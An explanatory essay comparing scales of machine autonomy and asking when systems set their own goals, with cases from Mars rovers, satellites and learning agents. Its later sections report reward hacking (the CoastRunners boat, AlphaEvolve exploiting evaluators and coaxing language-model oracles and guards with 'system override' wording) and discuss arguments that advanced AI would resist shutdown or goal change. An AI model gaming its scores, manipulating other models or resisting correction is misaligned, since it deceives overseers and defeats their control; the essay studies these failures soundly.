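Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum picks the rooms to clean and leaves for work. The vacuum sends the owner a report after each run and an alert if it gets stuck.

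| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 of 10 | It does the whole job and then reports |
| NIST's ALFUS | High for independence, low for mission and environment | It works alone on an easy job in a flat |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | It involves the owner only when it is stuck |
| Zheng and colleagues | About C3, used at A4 | It plans a job that a person defined, and nobody supervises the steps |

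These ratings can't be converted into one another because the two scales respond to different changes. If the owner turns off the reports but keeps the alerts, the vacuum moves to 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and stays at 4 on Feng and colleagues'. Suppose the owner then turns the reports back on, and the makers improve the vacuum until it can always free itself. They also remove every control during a run except the off switch. The vacuum returns to 7 on the older scale and rises to 5 on the newer one. So a 7 on the older scale can go with a 4 or a 5 on the newer one, and a 4 on the newer scale can go with a 7 or an 8 on the older one.

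The vacuum's rating on the ExxonMobil scales also conflicts with their rule that a C3 system should have a human supervisor. That rule makes sense for software that can corrupt a company's data, but it is excessive for a machine whose worst recurring fault is missing a corner. In all these versions, the vacuum's task is to clean the rooms its owner picked.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Defense Department had funded. It concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

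One objection is that a machine rarely has a single level. On a drone mission, software may fly between waypoints while one person operates the camera and another revises the plan. The division of labour can differ from one function to another, so the drone can be at several levels at once, and those levels may change between take-off, search and landing. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, and later users misread them as stages that a vehicle advances through in order.

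The other main complaint is that a level draws attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. The Board found that it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by drones that the public calls "unmanned". More data from Predator drones had led to a 30 per cent increase in the number of analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. A rating of the aircraft's autonomy would leave out all this human work. The figures don't prove that thinking in levels caused the staffing problem, since commanders had also gone from expecting 20 drone patrols to demanding 85 around the clock.

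The Board also argued that levels are poor targets for engineers. A team trying to reach the next level adds the computer functions in that level's description, but may neglect the displays an operator needs to notice that a plan no longer makes sense. The resulting machine works well in expected conditions but badly in others, so the military has to add staff to compensate.

The Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at each design: by the people involved, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; by the phase of the mission; and by the trade-offs, such as between performing best in expected conditions and being able to cope with surprises. The first two have much in common with a decision list.

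Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article in response to the Board's report, so it isn't an independent finding, but it adds some arguments. They point out that levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and physical action, as interchangeable, and that they don't help designers with teamwork between people and machines. They also doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy. The ExxonMobil scale, published long afterwards, supports this doubt. An agent at A1 carries out small tasks when someone calls on it, while an agent at A2 only gives advice, and it isn't obvious that the A2 agent has more autonomy.

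Some researchers also doubt whether levels predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber that the existing models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real life. This weakens the case for using a level to design a control room, but has less bearing on whether a level is a good label for a product.

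### What a shared convention makes possible

SAE International's defence of levels depends on this difference between a label and a design method. It describes J3016 as a convention "based upon reasoned agreement, rather than a technical specification", which imposes no requirements on anyone's product. J3016 is meant to clarify what the human driver has to do, help lawmakers settle which vehicles a rule covers, and save engineers time when they talk to one another. Some US states already define an autonomous vehicle as, roughly, one at level 3 or above, and writing a separate decision list for every car into law would be impractical.

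J3016 also avoids part of the Board's first objection. Its levels apply to whichever feature is on at the time, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. Each level specifies people's roles too, so the scale accounts for humans. At levels 4 and 5, those roles include a dispatcher and a remote assistant. But a level doesn't show how many cars share one assistant, so a Waymo taxi's level didn't indicate the backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

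Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Before connecting an agent to their own, other developers could tell from its certificate whether it will stop to consult someone. Zheng and colleagues argue for levels on more practical grounds, because lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to review the same systems and may ignore a method that is too complicated.

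I find the defenders persuasive about communication and the critics persuasive about design, and the two positions are compatible. An agreed scale helps communication, since nobody could have compared the 49 surgical robots without one. But people are also tempted to read a level as a measure of danger when it appears in a certificate or law. That reading fails in an example from Feng and colleagues, where an agent that can earn money by itself and an agent that needs one click of approval first are at different levels but pose similar risks.

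### Choosing between a level and a decision list

A level is the better choice for sorting many systems of the same kind, stating what a driver or surgeon has to do, or tracking how a field changes over time. Anyone who quotes a level should name the scale, the feature and the conditions, because "level 4 autonomy" alone could refer to a taxi, a surgical robot or a research agent. A clearer version is "SAE level 4, for driverless trips inside the mapped area".

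A decision list takes longer to prepare than a level rating, but it is worth the effort when studying one system in detail. Designers need it to divide the work between people and software. Investigators need it after an accident, because a remote agent's answer or a manager's choice of staffing may have mattered, and levels include neither. Unlike a level, the list also reliably shows who sets the task. If a company reports that its product has moved up a level, an assessor can compare the lists from before and after. In most cases, the changes will concern supervision, fallback or reporting, and a person will still set the task.

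## Systems that choose targets or generate goals

A decision list is hardest to fill in when software chooses its own targets or generates goals that nobody wrote down. A rover that chooses which rock to examine decides more than a drone that flies to coordinates, but it may have no more control over what its task is. Four steps lead from carrying out a task to setting one. A system may have a fixed task, select from options by criteria people supplied, generate new goals within a space developers designed, or revise the standard by which it judges goals.

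An assessor can place a system on one of these four steps by asking what would have to change for it to choose differently, and who can make that change. In principle, a robot vacuum could be on any of them.

| Step | What the vacuum does | What would have to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Cleans the kitchen, because its owner picked the kitchen | The instruction | The owner |
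| Selection | Cleans whichever room has the most dirt for the effort | The ranking rule | The makers |
| Goal generation | Gives itself exercises, such as following a wall without touching it | The range of exercises, or the rule for picking them | The makers |
| Revision of the standard | Stops valuing clean floors and starts valuing quiet rooms | The vacuum's own standard | The vacuum |

Only the last step clearly gives a system task-setting autonomy. The vacuum that generates its own exercises has goals its makers never thought of, but the exercises still serve the task of cleaning.

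### Applying the test

The assessor should imagine the same flat, with the dirt in the same places, and ask what would make the vacuum pick another room. The answer will be a criterion, such as a setting, a formula or a set of trained weights. Moving the dirt would also change the vacuum's choice, but every system that responds to its surroundings would pass that test.

Whether someone can change the criterion depends on access. A maker who sends out software updates can change the ranking rule, but an owner who can't open the settings cannot, even if the manual says otherwise. While a spacecraft is out of contact, no engineer can alter its criteria, but that doesn't mean the spacecraft can alter them itself. If training has spread the criterion over a network's weights, the developers may be able to change it by retraining the network, but without knowing exactly what they will get.

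If the system can change the criterion, the assessor has to ask the same question about whatever guides the change. The agent that learned Atari games revised its inner objective to improve an outer loss, which only the researchers could change. A system reaches the fourth step only if it can change its criterion and no further criterion under people's control guides the change.

### How a Mars rover picks a rock

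AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that picks rocks for Mars rovers to examine. The rover Opportunity first used it in 2010. Scientists have used it routinely on Curiosity since May 2016, and Perseverance has had it since 2022. Scientists normally choose targets from a rover's pictures and send commands for the next Martian day, so after a drive, a rover can spend hours of daylight before anyone on Earth has seen its new surroundings.

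Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light from the glowing vapour. To choose a target, AEGIS first takes a picture with the navigation cameras. A program called Rockster then detects edges in the picture and joins them into outlines of rocks. AEGIS measures each rock's size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance, and discards those that are out of range or unsafe to aim at, for example because the instrument would point too close to the sun. It ranks the rest against a "target profile" that the scientists have set, and points ChemCam at the best match. A full run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on a 133-megahertz processor.

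*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, the software selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time. The expected rate without intelligent targeting was about 24 per cent. According to NASA JPL, the rates over roughly the first four years of use were above 86 per cent with intelligent targeting and below 20 per cent without it.

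AEGIS is being compared with a very weak alternative. NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* explains that before AEGIS, the team sometimes told the rover to fire at a preset angle, and half of those shots hit soil. A scientist looking at the same picture might choose targets as well as the software or better, but couldn't do so in time. The hit rate also measures how often AEGIS picked what the scientists wanted, so a high rate is evidence that it carries out their wishes.

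Francis and Estlin, who both worked on AEGIS, write in *Automating Science on Mars* (2018) that Curiosity can "choose its own science targets". This is fair in that nobody on Earth picked the rock. But to make the software choose a dark boulder instead of a pale slab from the same picture, scientists would edit the target profile, which the rover can't do itself. AEGIS therefore belongs at the second step.

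AEGIS also has a mode in which scientists choose the target, a narrow mineral vein, and the software only corrects the aim. The mast that points the instrument is typically off by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of three metres, which is enough to miss a vein. If an assessor gave AEGIS a single row in a decision list, the list would not show the difference between the two modes.

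Selecting targets can also influence decisions that people make later. The highest chlorine reading ChemCam has taken came from a rock that AEGIS picked, and the science team followed it up. On Perseverance, readings from AEGIS targets once showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team moved on without spending time on a sample. People still decide where the rovers drive, but they increasingly base those decisions on readings from rocks that AEGIS chose. By 11 May 2026, the software had picked 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

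### A satellite that skips clouds

Clouds block the view of Earth-observing satellites up to two-thirds of the time. In July 2025, NASA tested software that lets a commercial satellite, CogniSAT-6, choose in flight which pictures to take. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes the procedure, called dynamic targeting. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. An algorithm trained to recognise clouds analyses the picture, and planning software works out where to point the camera. The satellite then tilts back and photographs the clear patches as it passes over them. If the scene is cloudy, it cancels the picture to save storage space. The process takes 60 to 90 seconds, without human involvement.

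Cancelling a picture because clouds blocked the view was still part of carrying out the task, which was to collect usable pictures of the ground.

Scientists set the criterion the satellite uses to choose its targets, as NASA's next planned test shows. The team intended to use dynamic targeting to hunt for storms, so the satellite would look for clouds instead of avoiding them. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) explains that researchers give priority to particular cloud types when they study storms and to clear sky when they need to see the surface. The same view can therefore lead to opposite choices, depending on what the scientists want to study. The JPL team wrote separate algorithms for each use.

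Future versions may be harder to assess. The laboratory plans to have one satellite analyse its observations and send a target to another following behind. The second satellite would receive an instruction that no human wrote, and someone looking only at its records might not find the scientists' criterion. Weapons that select targets also belong at this step, though the consequences of a bad criterion are far worse.

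Although nobody listed the rocks or the clear patches in advance, AEGIS and dynamic targeting differ from systems that generate goals because each considers only one kind of option. AEGIS chooses which rocks to fire a laser at, and it would not propose measuring the wind, whatever rocks it found.

### Goals in response to surprises

Goal-driven autonomy is a design for agents that have to deal with events their plans didn't allow for. These agents form expectations, detect a discrepancy, explain it, form a goal and manage their current goals, then repeat the cycle. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described an early example in 2010, an agent that worked in a naval training simulation.

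Suppose an underwater vehicle is mapping the seabed. Its planner predicts that the battery will be at 80 per cent after the first leg, but the reading is 65 per cent. The software infers that a strong current is the cause, because the vehicle has also drifted sideways, which a faulty battery wouldn't explain. It then forms a new goal, to find calmer water. Goal management decides whether to pursue this goal before the mapping, postpone it or replace the mapping with it.

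The operator never mentioned calmer water, but the goal still depended on how engineers had linked strong currents to a response. If they had linked them to surfacing and calling for help, the same reading would have produced a different goal. In early systems people wrote these links as rules, and agents have since learned some of them. Either way, the new goal matters because it helps with the map or protects the vehicle, and people wanted both.

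Goal management deserves more attention from an assessor than goal formation, because it can set aside the operator's goal. If engineers set the battery level at which the vehicle abandons the map, they made that decision. If the vehicle learned when to abandon maps by trial and error, nobody chose the exact limit, and the assessor should find out what score the vehicle was trained to improve.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, which separates a mission from the goals that serve it, describes a similar mechanism for an agent's own upkeep. When a self-driving car's battery falls below 15 per cent, the software produces a "meta-goal", a set of goals that could each solve the problem: recharge at station A, recharge at station B or return to base. A "value system" then rates the usefulness of each outcome and picks one of the goals. Designers can store the options in advance, derive them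 from rules or have the system learn them.

Some of the resulting goals sound human. In another of the paper's examples, a factory robot with a faulty sensor delivers packages to the wrong places, and the other machines stop relying on it. The robot then generates goals, such as asking for a diagnostic check or offering to make test deliveries, so that the other machines will rely on it again. These goals serve its mission of delivering packages, which it can't do if no other machine relies on it, though they might look like concern for its reputation. The architecture is a proposal for building such agents, so these examples illustrate the design and aren't evidence of what machines already do.

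The same design allows an agent to break a rule, such as a traffic law, when its value system gives another goal more weight. The agent's mission would stay the same, but people on the road would have good reason to be alarmed.

### Practice goals and invented problems

Some agents invent goals in order to learn. Cédric Colas and colleagues call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent produces a goal, tries to reach it, checks whether it succeeded and rewards itself accordingly. Each goal needs its own test of success, because no researcher has written a reward for it.

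The agent also needs a way to decide what to practise, and one common rule favours goals at which its success rate $s$ is changing fastest:

$$LP(g) = \left| s_{\text{recent}}(g) - s_{\text{earlier}}(g) \right|$$

Here $g$ is a goal and $LP$ stands for learning progress. Suppose a simulated robot arm's success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent at pushing a block and from 20 to 45 per cent at stacking two, and has stayed at 0 for stacking ten. Its learning progress is 1 percentage point for pushing, 25 for stacking two and 0 for stacking ten, so it practises stacking two. If the researchers had programmed it to prefer the task it does best, it would practise pushing instead.

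In one experiment by Colas and colleagues, an agent learned sentences describing what it had done and recombined their words to describe things it hadn't tried. This can produce goals that no researcher had in mind, including impossible ones, such as making a lamp grow. The researchers still chose the simulated world, the way of forming sentences and the reason for practising. Researchers usually also test such an agent afterwards on goals they choose themselves, to see whether the practice helped. An assessor should check whether the part that generates goals is still running after release, because without it the finished system may do only what its users ask.

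AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, creates its own practice problems while working on one that people gave it. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For the hardest problems, it generates a very large number of variants, such as special cases or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils, it solved three problems, including the hardest, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

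If the original problem concerns all whole numbers, one of AlphaProof's variants might cover only the even ones. Nobody asked AlphaProof to prove that variant, and most variants would probably interest no one. They are useful only for reaching the proof that someone did ask for. AlphaProof can also generate only goals that are statements in Lean, so it can't generate the goal of entering a different competition.

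The space of possible goals can be much wider than this. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that proposes its own next targets, uses a language model, which can express almost any goal in words. Its developers instructed it to discover as many diverse things as possible. Changing that instruction would change what it proposes, so Voyager still belongs at the third step, but its next goal is much harder for its developers to predict than AlphaProof's is for its developers.

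### Luck and d'Inverno on motivation

Some computer scientists think that generating goals is what makes an agent autonomous. In their 1995 paper *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno define an agent as an object with goals and an autonomous agent as an agent that also has motivations. Their definition of an agent is so broad that it includes a cup while it holds someone's coffee, because the cup serves that person's goal. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to goals but doesn't describe a particular state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

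Luck and d'Inverno's example of a machine with motivations is a robot in a car factory. Its motivations are achievement, which means fitting tyres; hunger, which means keeping its battery charged; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. It normally fits tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power is low and the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat. They call this robot autonomous because its goals arise in response to its surroundings and aren't imposed from outside.

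They also give a formal rule for producing goals, which in simplified notation is

$$G_{\text{new}} = G \cup \arg\max_{S \subseteq B} E(M, G, S)$$

$G$ is the set of goals the agent already has, $M$ its motivations and $B$ a store of known goals. $E$ measures how well a set of goals $S$ would serve the motivations. The agent compares the possible sets and adds the best one to $G$.

This rule can only "generate" goals that are already in the store $B$, so by the four steps it is a fairly ordinary selection rule. For example, the tyre robot has recharging on its list before its battery runs low.

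A later paper, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, gives each motivation a strength, which can be fixed or vary with circumstances. In a simple design, the strongest motivation controls the agent. Suppose the tyre robot's achievement has a fixed strength of 5, and its hunger is 10 multiplied by the fraction of the battery that is empty. At 60 per cent charge its hunger is 4 and it fits tyres, and at 40 per cent its hunger is 6 and it recharges. If the factory's engineers raised achievement to 8, the robot would keep working until the battery fell below 20 per cent, without their having to order it to.

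An engineer could also relabel the rule that sends a vacuum to its charger as hunger. The vacuum would then count as having a motivation without changing in any other way, and it would be odd if this made it autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe could reply that competing motivations let an agent respond differently to the same situation, which a single fixed rule doesn't. That makes an agent more flexible, but only in how it pursues the motivations it was given, which is still execution.

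They accept much of this. They think nobody can control an autonomous agent's goals from outside, but that designers can guide it by building in suitable motivations. They also warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in systems that control tanks or missiles.

### Does every choice rest on a supplied criterion?

Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations partly to stop a regress. If every agent gets its goals from another agent, the chain never ends, so they end it with agents that produce goals from their own motivations. But we can then ask where the motivations came from, and in the tyre robot's case, engineers supplied them.

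A sceptic can turn this into a general argument that machines never set their own tasks. A system chooses by some criterion. If it also chose that criterion, it must have used another one to do so. Since no system has infinitely many criteria, it must have started with one it didn't choose. In a machine, people supplied that first criterion, directly or through training. The OECD's view that even the sub-objectives a system develops can be traced back to a human is a version of this argument.

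The argument that a machine can't choose its own goals if they stem from something it didn't choose applies equally to people. Nobody chooses to be born curious or to feel hunger, and parents and teachers supply many of the standards that people later use to judge their own lives. If a geologist leaves her field for politics because she has come to care more about justice, some unchosen part of her character presumably contributed to the change. Most people would still say that she changed her own goal.

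The geologist and the rover still differ, but more in who controls their criteria now than in where those criteria first came from. Scientists can rewrite a rover's target profile before its next run, but they can't directly edit the geologist's curiosity. So the test is who can change a criterion now. It gives a useful answer for AEGIS without settling whether any human or machine is the ultimate source of its own choices.

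"People supplied it" also covers very different amounts of influence. AEGIS's operators state what kind of rock they want, whereas the developers of a system that learns its criteria supply a training process and may be surprised by the result. The fact that people started the process would be little comfort if the system ended up with a standard that nobody intended and nobody could correct.

### Would a system change its final goal?

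The long dispute over the fourth step has mostly concerned AI far more capable than narrow systems. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro expected advanced systems to resist taking it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In a 2008 talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained why they would protect those functions. For example, a system that loves books would work against its original goal if it acquired the goal of burning them.

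The argument depends on which goal judges the change. Suppose a system wants to win as many games of chess as possible. If it keeps this goal it expects to win 100 games, and if it rewrites itself to want victories at draughts it expects to win 2 games of chess. It makes the decision while it still cares about chess, so it compares

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{chess}} \mid \text{keep}] = 100 \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{chess}} \mid \text{switch}] = 2$$

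and keeps its goal. The draughts it would have enjoyed winning afterwards don't count.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent would constantly change its subgoals as it learned more. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent adopting a new final goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. The agent might already have a goal about what kind of agent to become. Or part of its goal might take up so much storage, for so little use, that the agent would be better off deleting that part. Omohundro also mentions the storage case, and adds that an agent could deter attackers by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge. In most of these cases the old goal still provides the reason for changing it.

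The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig claims in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that the argument fails for general AI because it treats a goal as separate from an agent's understanding of the world. He thinks the meaning of a goal depends on that understanding. He uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible and which converts the whole universe into them. Such an AI would have to decide whether something shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when there is no paper left to clip. A technical definition only postpones the problem, since its terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, nobody today could carry out an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed was released in burning, without first deciding how to interpret the word.

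Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand that goals get their force from values, so it would adopt only the goals that its own values supported. He thinks humans sometimes change what they pursue for this reason. Defenders of the opposing view say that people change because evolution left them with muddled motives and no final goal to begin with, and he grants that this is probably true in some cases.

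His point about meaning is the more convincing of the two. If a system learned something that changed how it interpreted its goal, it could behave in a completely new way without deciding to change the goal. Totschnig calls the point about values incontrovertible, but Bostrom had already argued that knowing a goal has no justification may not motivate an agent to drop it, so an AI could understand every argument against making paper clips and still make them.

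In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) gives a more practical reply to Totschnig. She points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly alter its utility function might still do so by mistake. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as settling for an action that is good enough, which weakens the argument that they would always protect their goals. But she doubts that an agent has to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI whose fixed goal was to benefit humanity might make paper clips until there were enough and then take up something else, and most people would call that autonomous. By the test, though, whether it was autonomous would depend on who had defined "benefit" and whether they could still correct it.

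### Narrow systems with no final goal to protect

The hospital's X-ray model fits neither side of this dispute. Like most frozen networks, it has no stored final goal to defend or reconsider. It also can't predict what would happen if someone altered its weights, and neither of its two outputs could alter them. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can model the future effects of their actions, at least to some extent. Totschnig's applies only to systems with a general understanding of the world, and he says a self-driving car can't come to doubt its goal because it can learn only about traffic.

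Some narrow systems store a criterion. AEGIS has its target profile, and a cleaning robot may have a setting for the penalty for each step. But the arguments depend on more than a stored criterion. AEGIS compares rocks, and editing the profile is never one of its options. A software fault could overwrite the profile and change which rocks the rover chooses, but the rover would not have chosen to make that change.

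Chess shows the gap most clearly because it was Omohundro's own example. He predicted that a chess robot would resist being turned off unless people designed it very carefully, because it couldn't win any more games once it was off. AlphaZero looks ahead and scores the end of a game by a stored rule, but it searches only chess positions. Being switched off isn't a chess position, and none of AlphaZero's 4,672 moves would prevent it. Omohundro was writing about systems that become powerful enough to understand and improve themselves, and a chess program that could do that would no longer be narrow.

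## Unexpected behaviour without a change of task

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum comes home to find the bedroom dirty and the machine driving in circles in the hall. There are five possible explanations for this apparent change of task, and only in the last has the task actually changed.

| Cause | What could have happened to the vacuum | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was misspecified | Its makers score it on distance driven with the brush running, and the hall is the easiest place to drive | The odd behaviour scores well |
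| The system learned a proxy | In its training homes the dirt always lay on dark floors, so it learned to seek dark floors, and the hall is dark | Skilful behaviour that scores badly in new conditions |
| It left its operating domain | A mirror in the hall confuses its sensors | Clumsy or erratic behaviour that scores badly |
| A person changed the objective or inputs | Somebody redrew the cleaning zone on the app | The behaviour began after the change |
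| The system revised its task | It replaced its own standard for a good run | The standard changed, and no person changed it |

Researchers usually call the first cause specification gaming or reward hacking, where a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system in new conditions competently pursues something other than what the training reward was meant to teach.

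### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

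The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Its training rewarded score, so it was still doing the task it had been trained to do, even though it might look to an observer as if it had abandoned the game.

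To see how this can happen, suppose a lap takes two minutes and passes 30 targets, while a circle in the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three. In two minutes the circling boat hits 36. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a general definition of this situation by Skalse and colleagues. Write $\hat r$ for the reward the developers wrote, $r^*$ for the one they wanted, and $J$ for the total a policy can expect to collect. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies for which

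$$J_{\hat r}(\text{circle}) > J_{\hat r}(\text{race}) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{r^*}(\text{circle}) < J_{r^*}(\text{race})$$

By this definition CoastRunners was hackable before any agent had played it, and training only had to find the lagoon.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a case of reward shaping, giving an agent small rewards on the way to a larger goal. Shaping makes learning easier but can change which behaviour is best, as it did here. Potential-based shaping avoids this. In the simplest version, the boat would gain points for moving forward along the course and lose the same number for moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

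Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, explains why such mistakes are easy to miss. A stand-in for the real objective can work well across the usual range of behaviour and fail outside it. People racing the boat in the ordinary way hit plenty of targets because the targets are on the route, so their scores would not have revealed the problem. Laidlaw proposes training a system to pursue the stand-in while staying close to a reference behaviour, such as ordinary racing. This would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it could stop a system from finding good new strategies.

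### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

This also happens with newer systems and more careful users. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings of shapes. A language model writes many variants of a computer program, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each one. The next round starts from the best programs.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematicians observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited a flaw in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One common flaw was an evaluator that checked only at separate points a condition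 that was supposed to hold everywhere.

One of the problems, from Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample, and the score depended on how nearly equal the distances were. A program can make distances almost equal by pushing corners very close together, without finding a counterexample. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the corners made the score worse. With this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none with four.

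In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to guess a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct guess, lost 1 unit each time it checked the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it asked a question of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function. The oracle had instructions to answer simple questions and never give the function away. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wordings that led the oracle to repeat the whole function, and the best programs were the ones that got it to do so fastest. The trick stopped working when the mathematicians restricted the oracle to answering "yes" or "no".

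If changing the rules of the game removes the odd behaviour and returns the search to the function, that is good evidence that the fault was in the rules.

One case was a logic puzzle in which three guards stand in front of three doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that in theory wins $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes when answering the questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and its programs began telling the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, which raised the average to $110.

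The scores suggest that AlphaEvolve was still carrying out its task, though someone who read only that proposal might conclude that it had decided to hack its environment instead of solving a puzzle. The evaluator measured average winnings across all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, each change in the wording raised that average, and nothing in the score penalised lying to a guard. A system's written plans can help explain how it gets its score, but they aren't enough to show that its task has changed.

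The assessor also has to be clear about which score to use, as a tiling problem shows. The aim was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. For a grid of 2,025 by 2,025, a simple method takes 4,048 tiles and the best one takes 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for all of those sizes but performed inconsistently on others. An assessor using the evaluator's score would call the result perfect and the evaluator too narrow, whereas to an assessor scoring all sizes, the program would seem to have learned the wrong thing.

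### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also go wrong when its reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game with software-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

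The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach and left the rest of the game as it was. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had probably been heading for the end all along, and moving the coin revealed this goal rather than changing it. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same points throughout training, so training did not favour learning one over the other.

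"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might have been running to the right or running to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was in view. So the critic and the part that chose the moves had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

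Agents learned other proxies in other games. One agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Another agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a change of task.

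The CoinRun problem is fairly easy to reduce if developers know about it. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent behaved correctly in levels with displaced coins, although it received no reward information there. But that agent kept learning in those levels, so its test was easier than the original agents', which had never seen them.

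Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when a proxy can survive training. Suppose a perfect run earns 1, and an agent that always runs right earns 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on levels with a displaced coin. If 1 per cent of training levels have a displaced coin, this agent averages 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and developers who accept anything within 0.02 of it could accept this agent. If 90 per cent of levels have a displaced coin after release, its average falls to 0.1. In general, a proxy can survive if

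$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that expose the proxy and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the developers tolerate.

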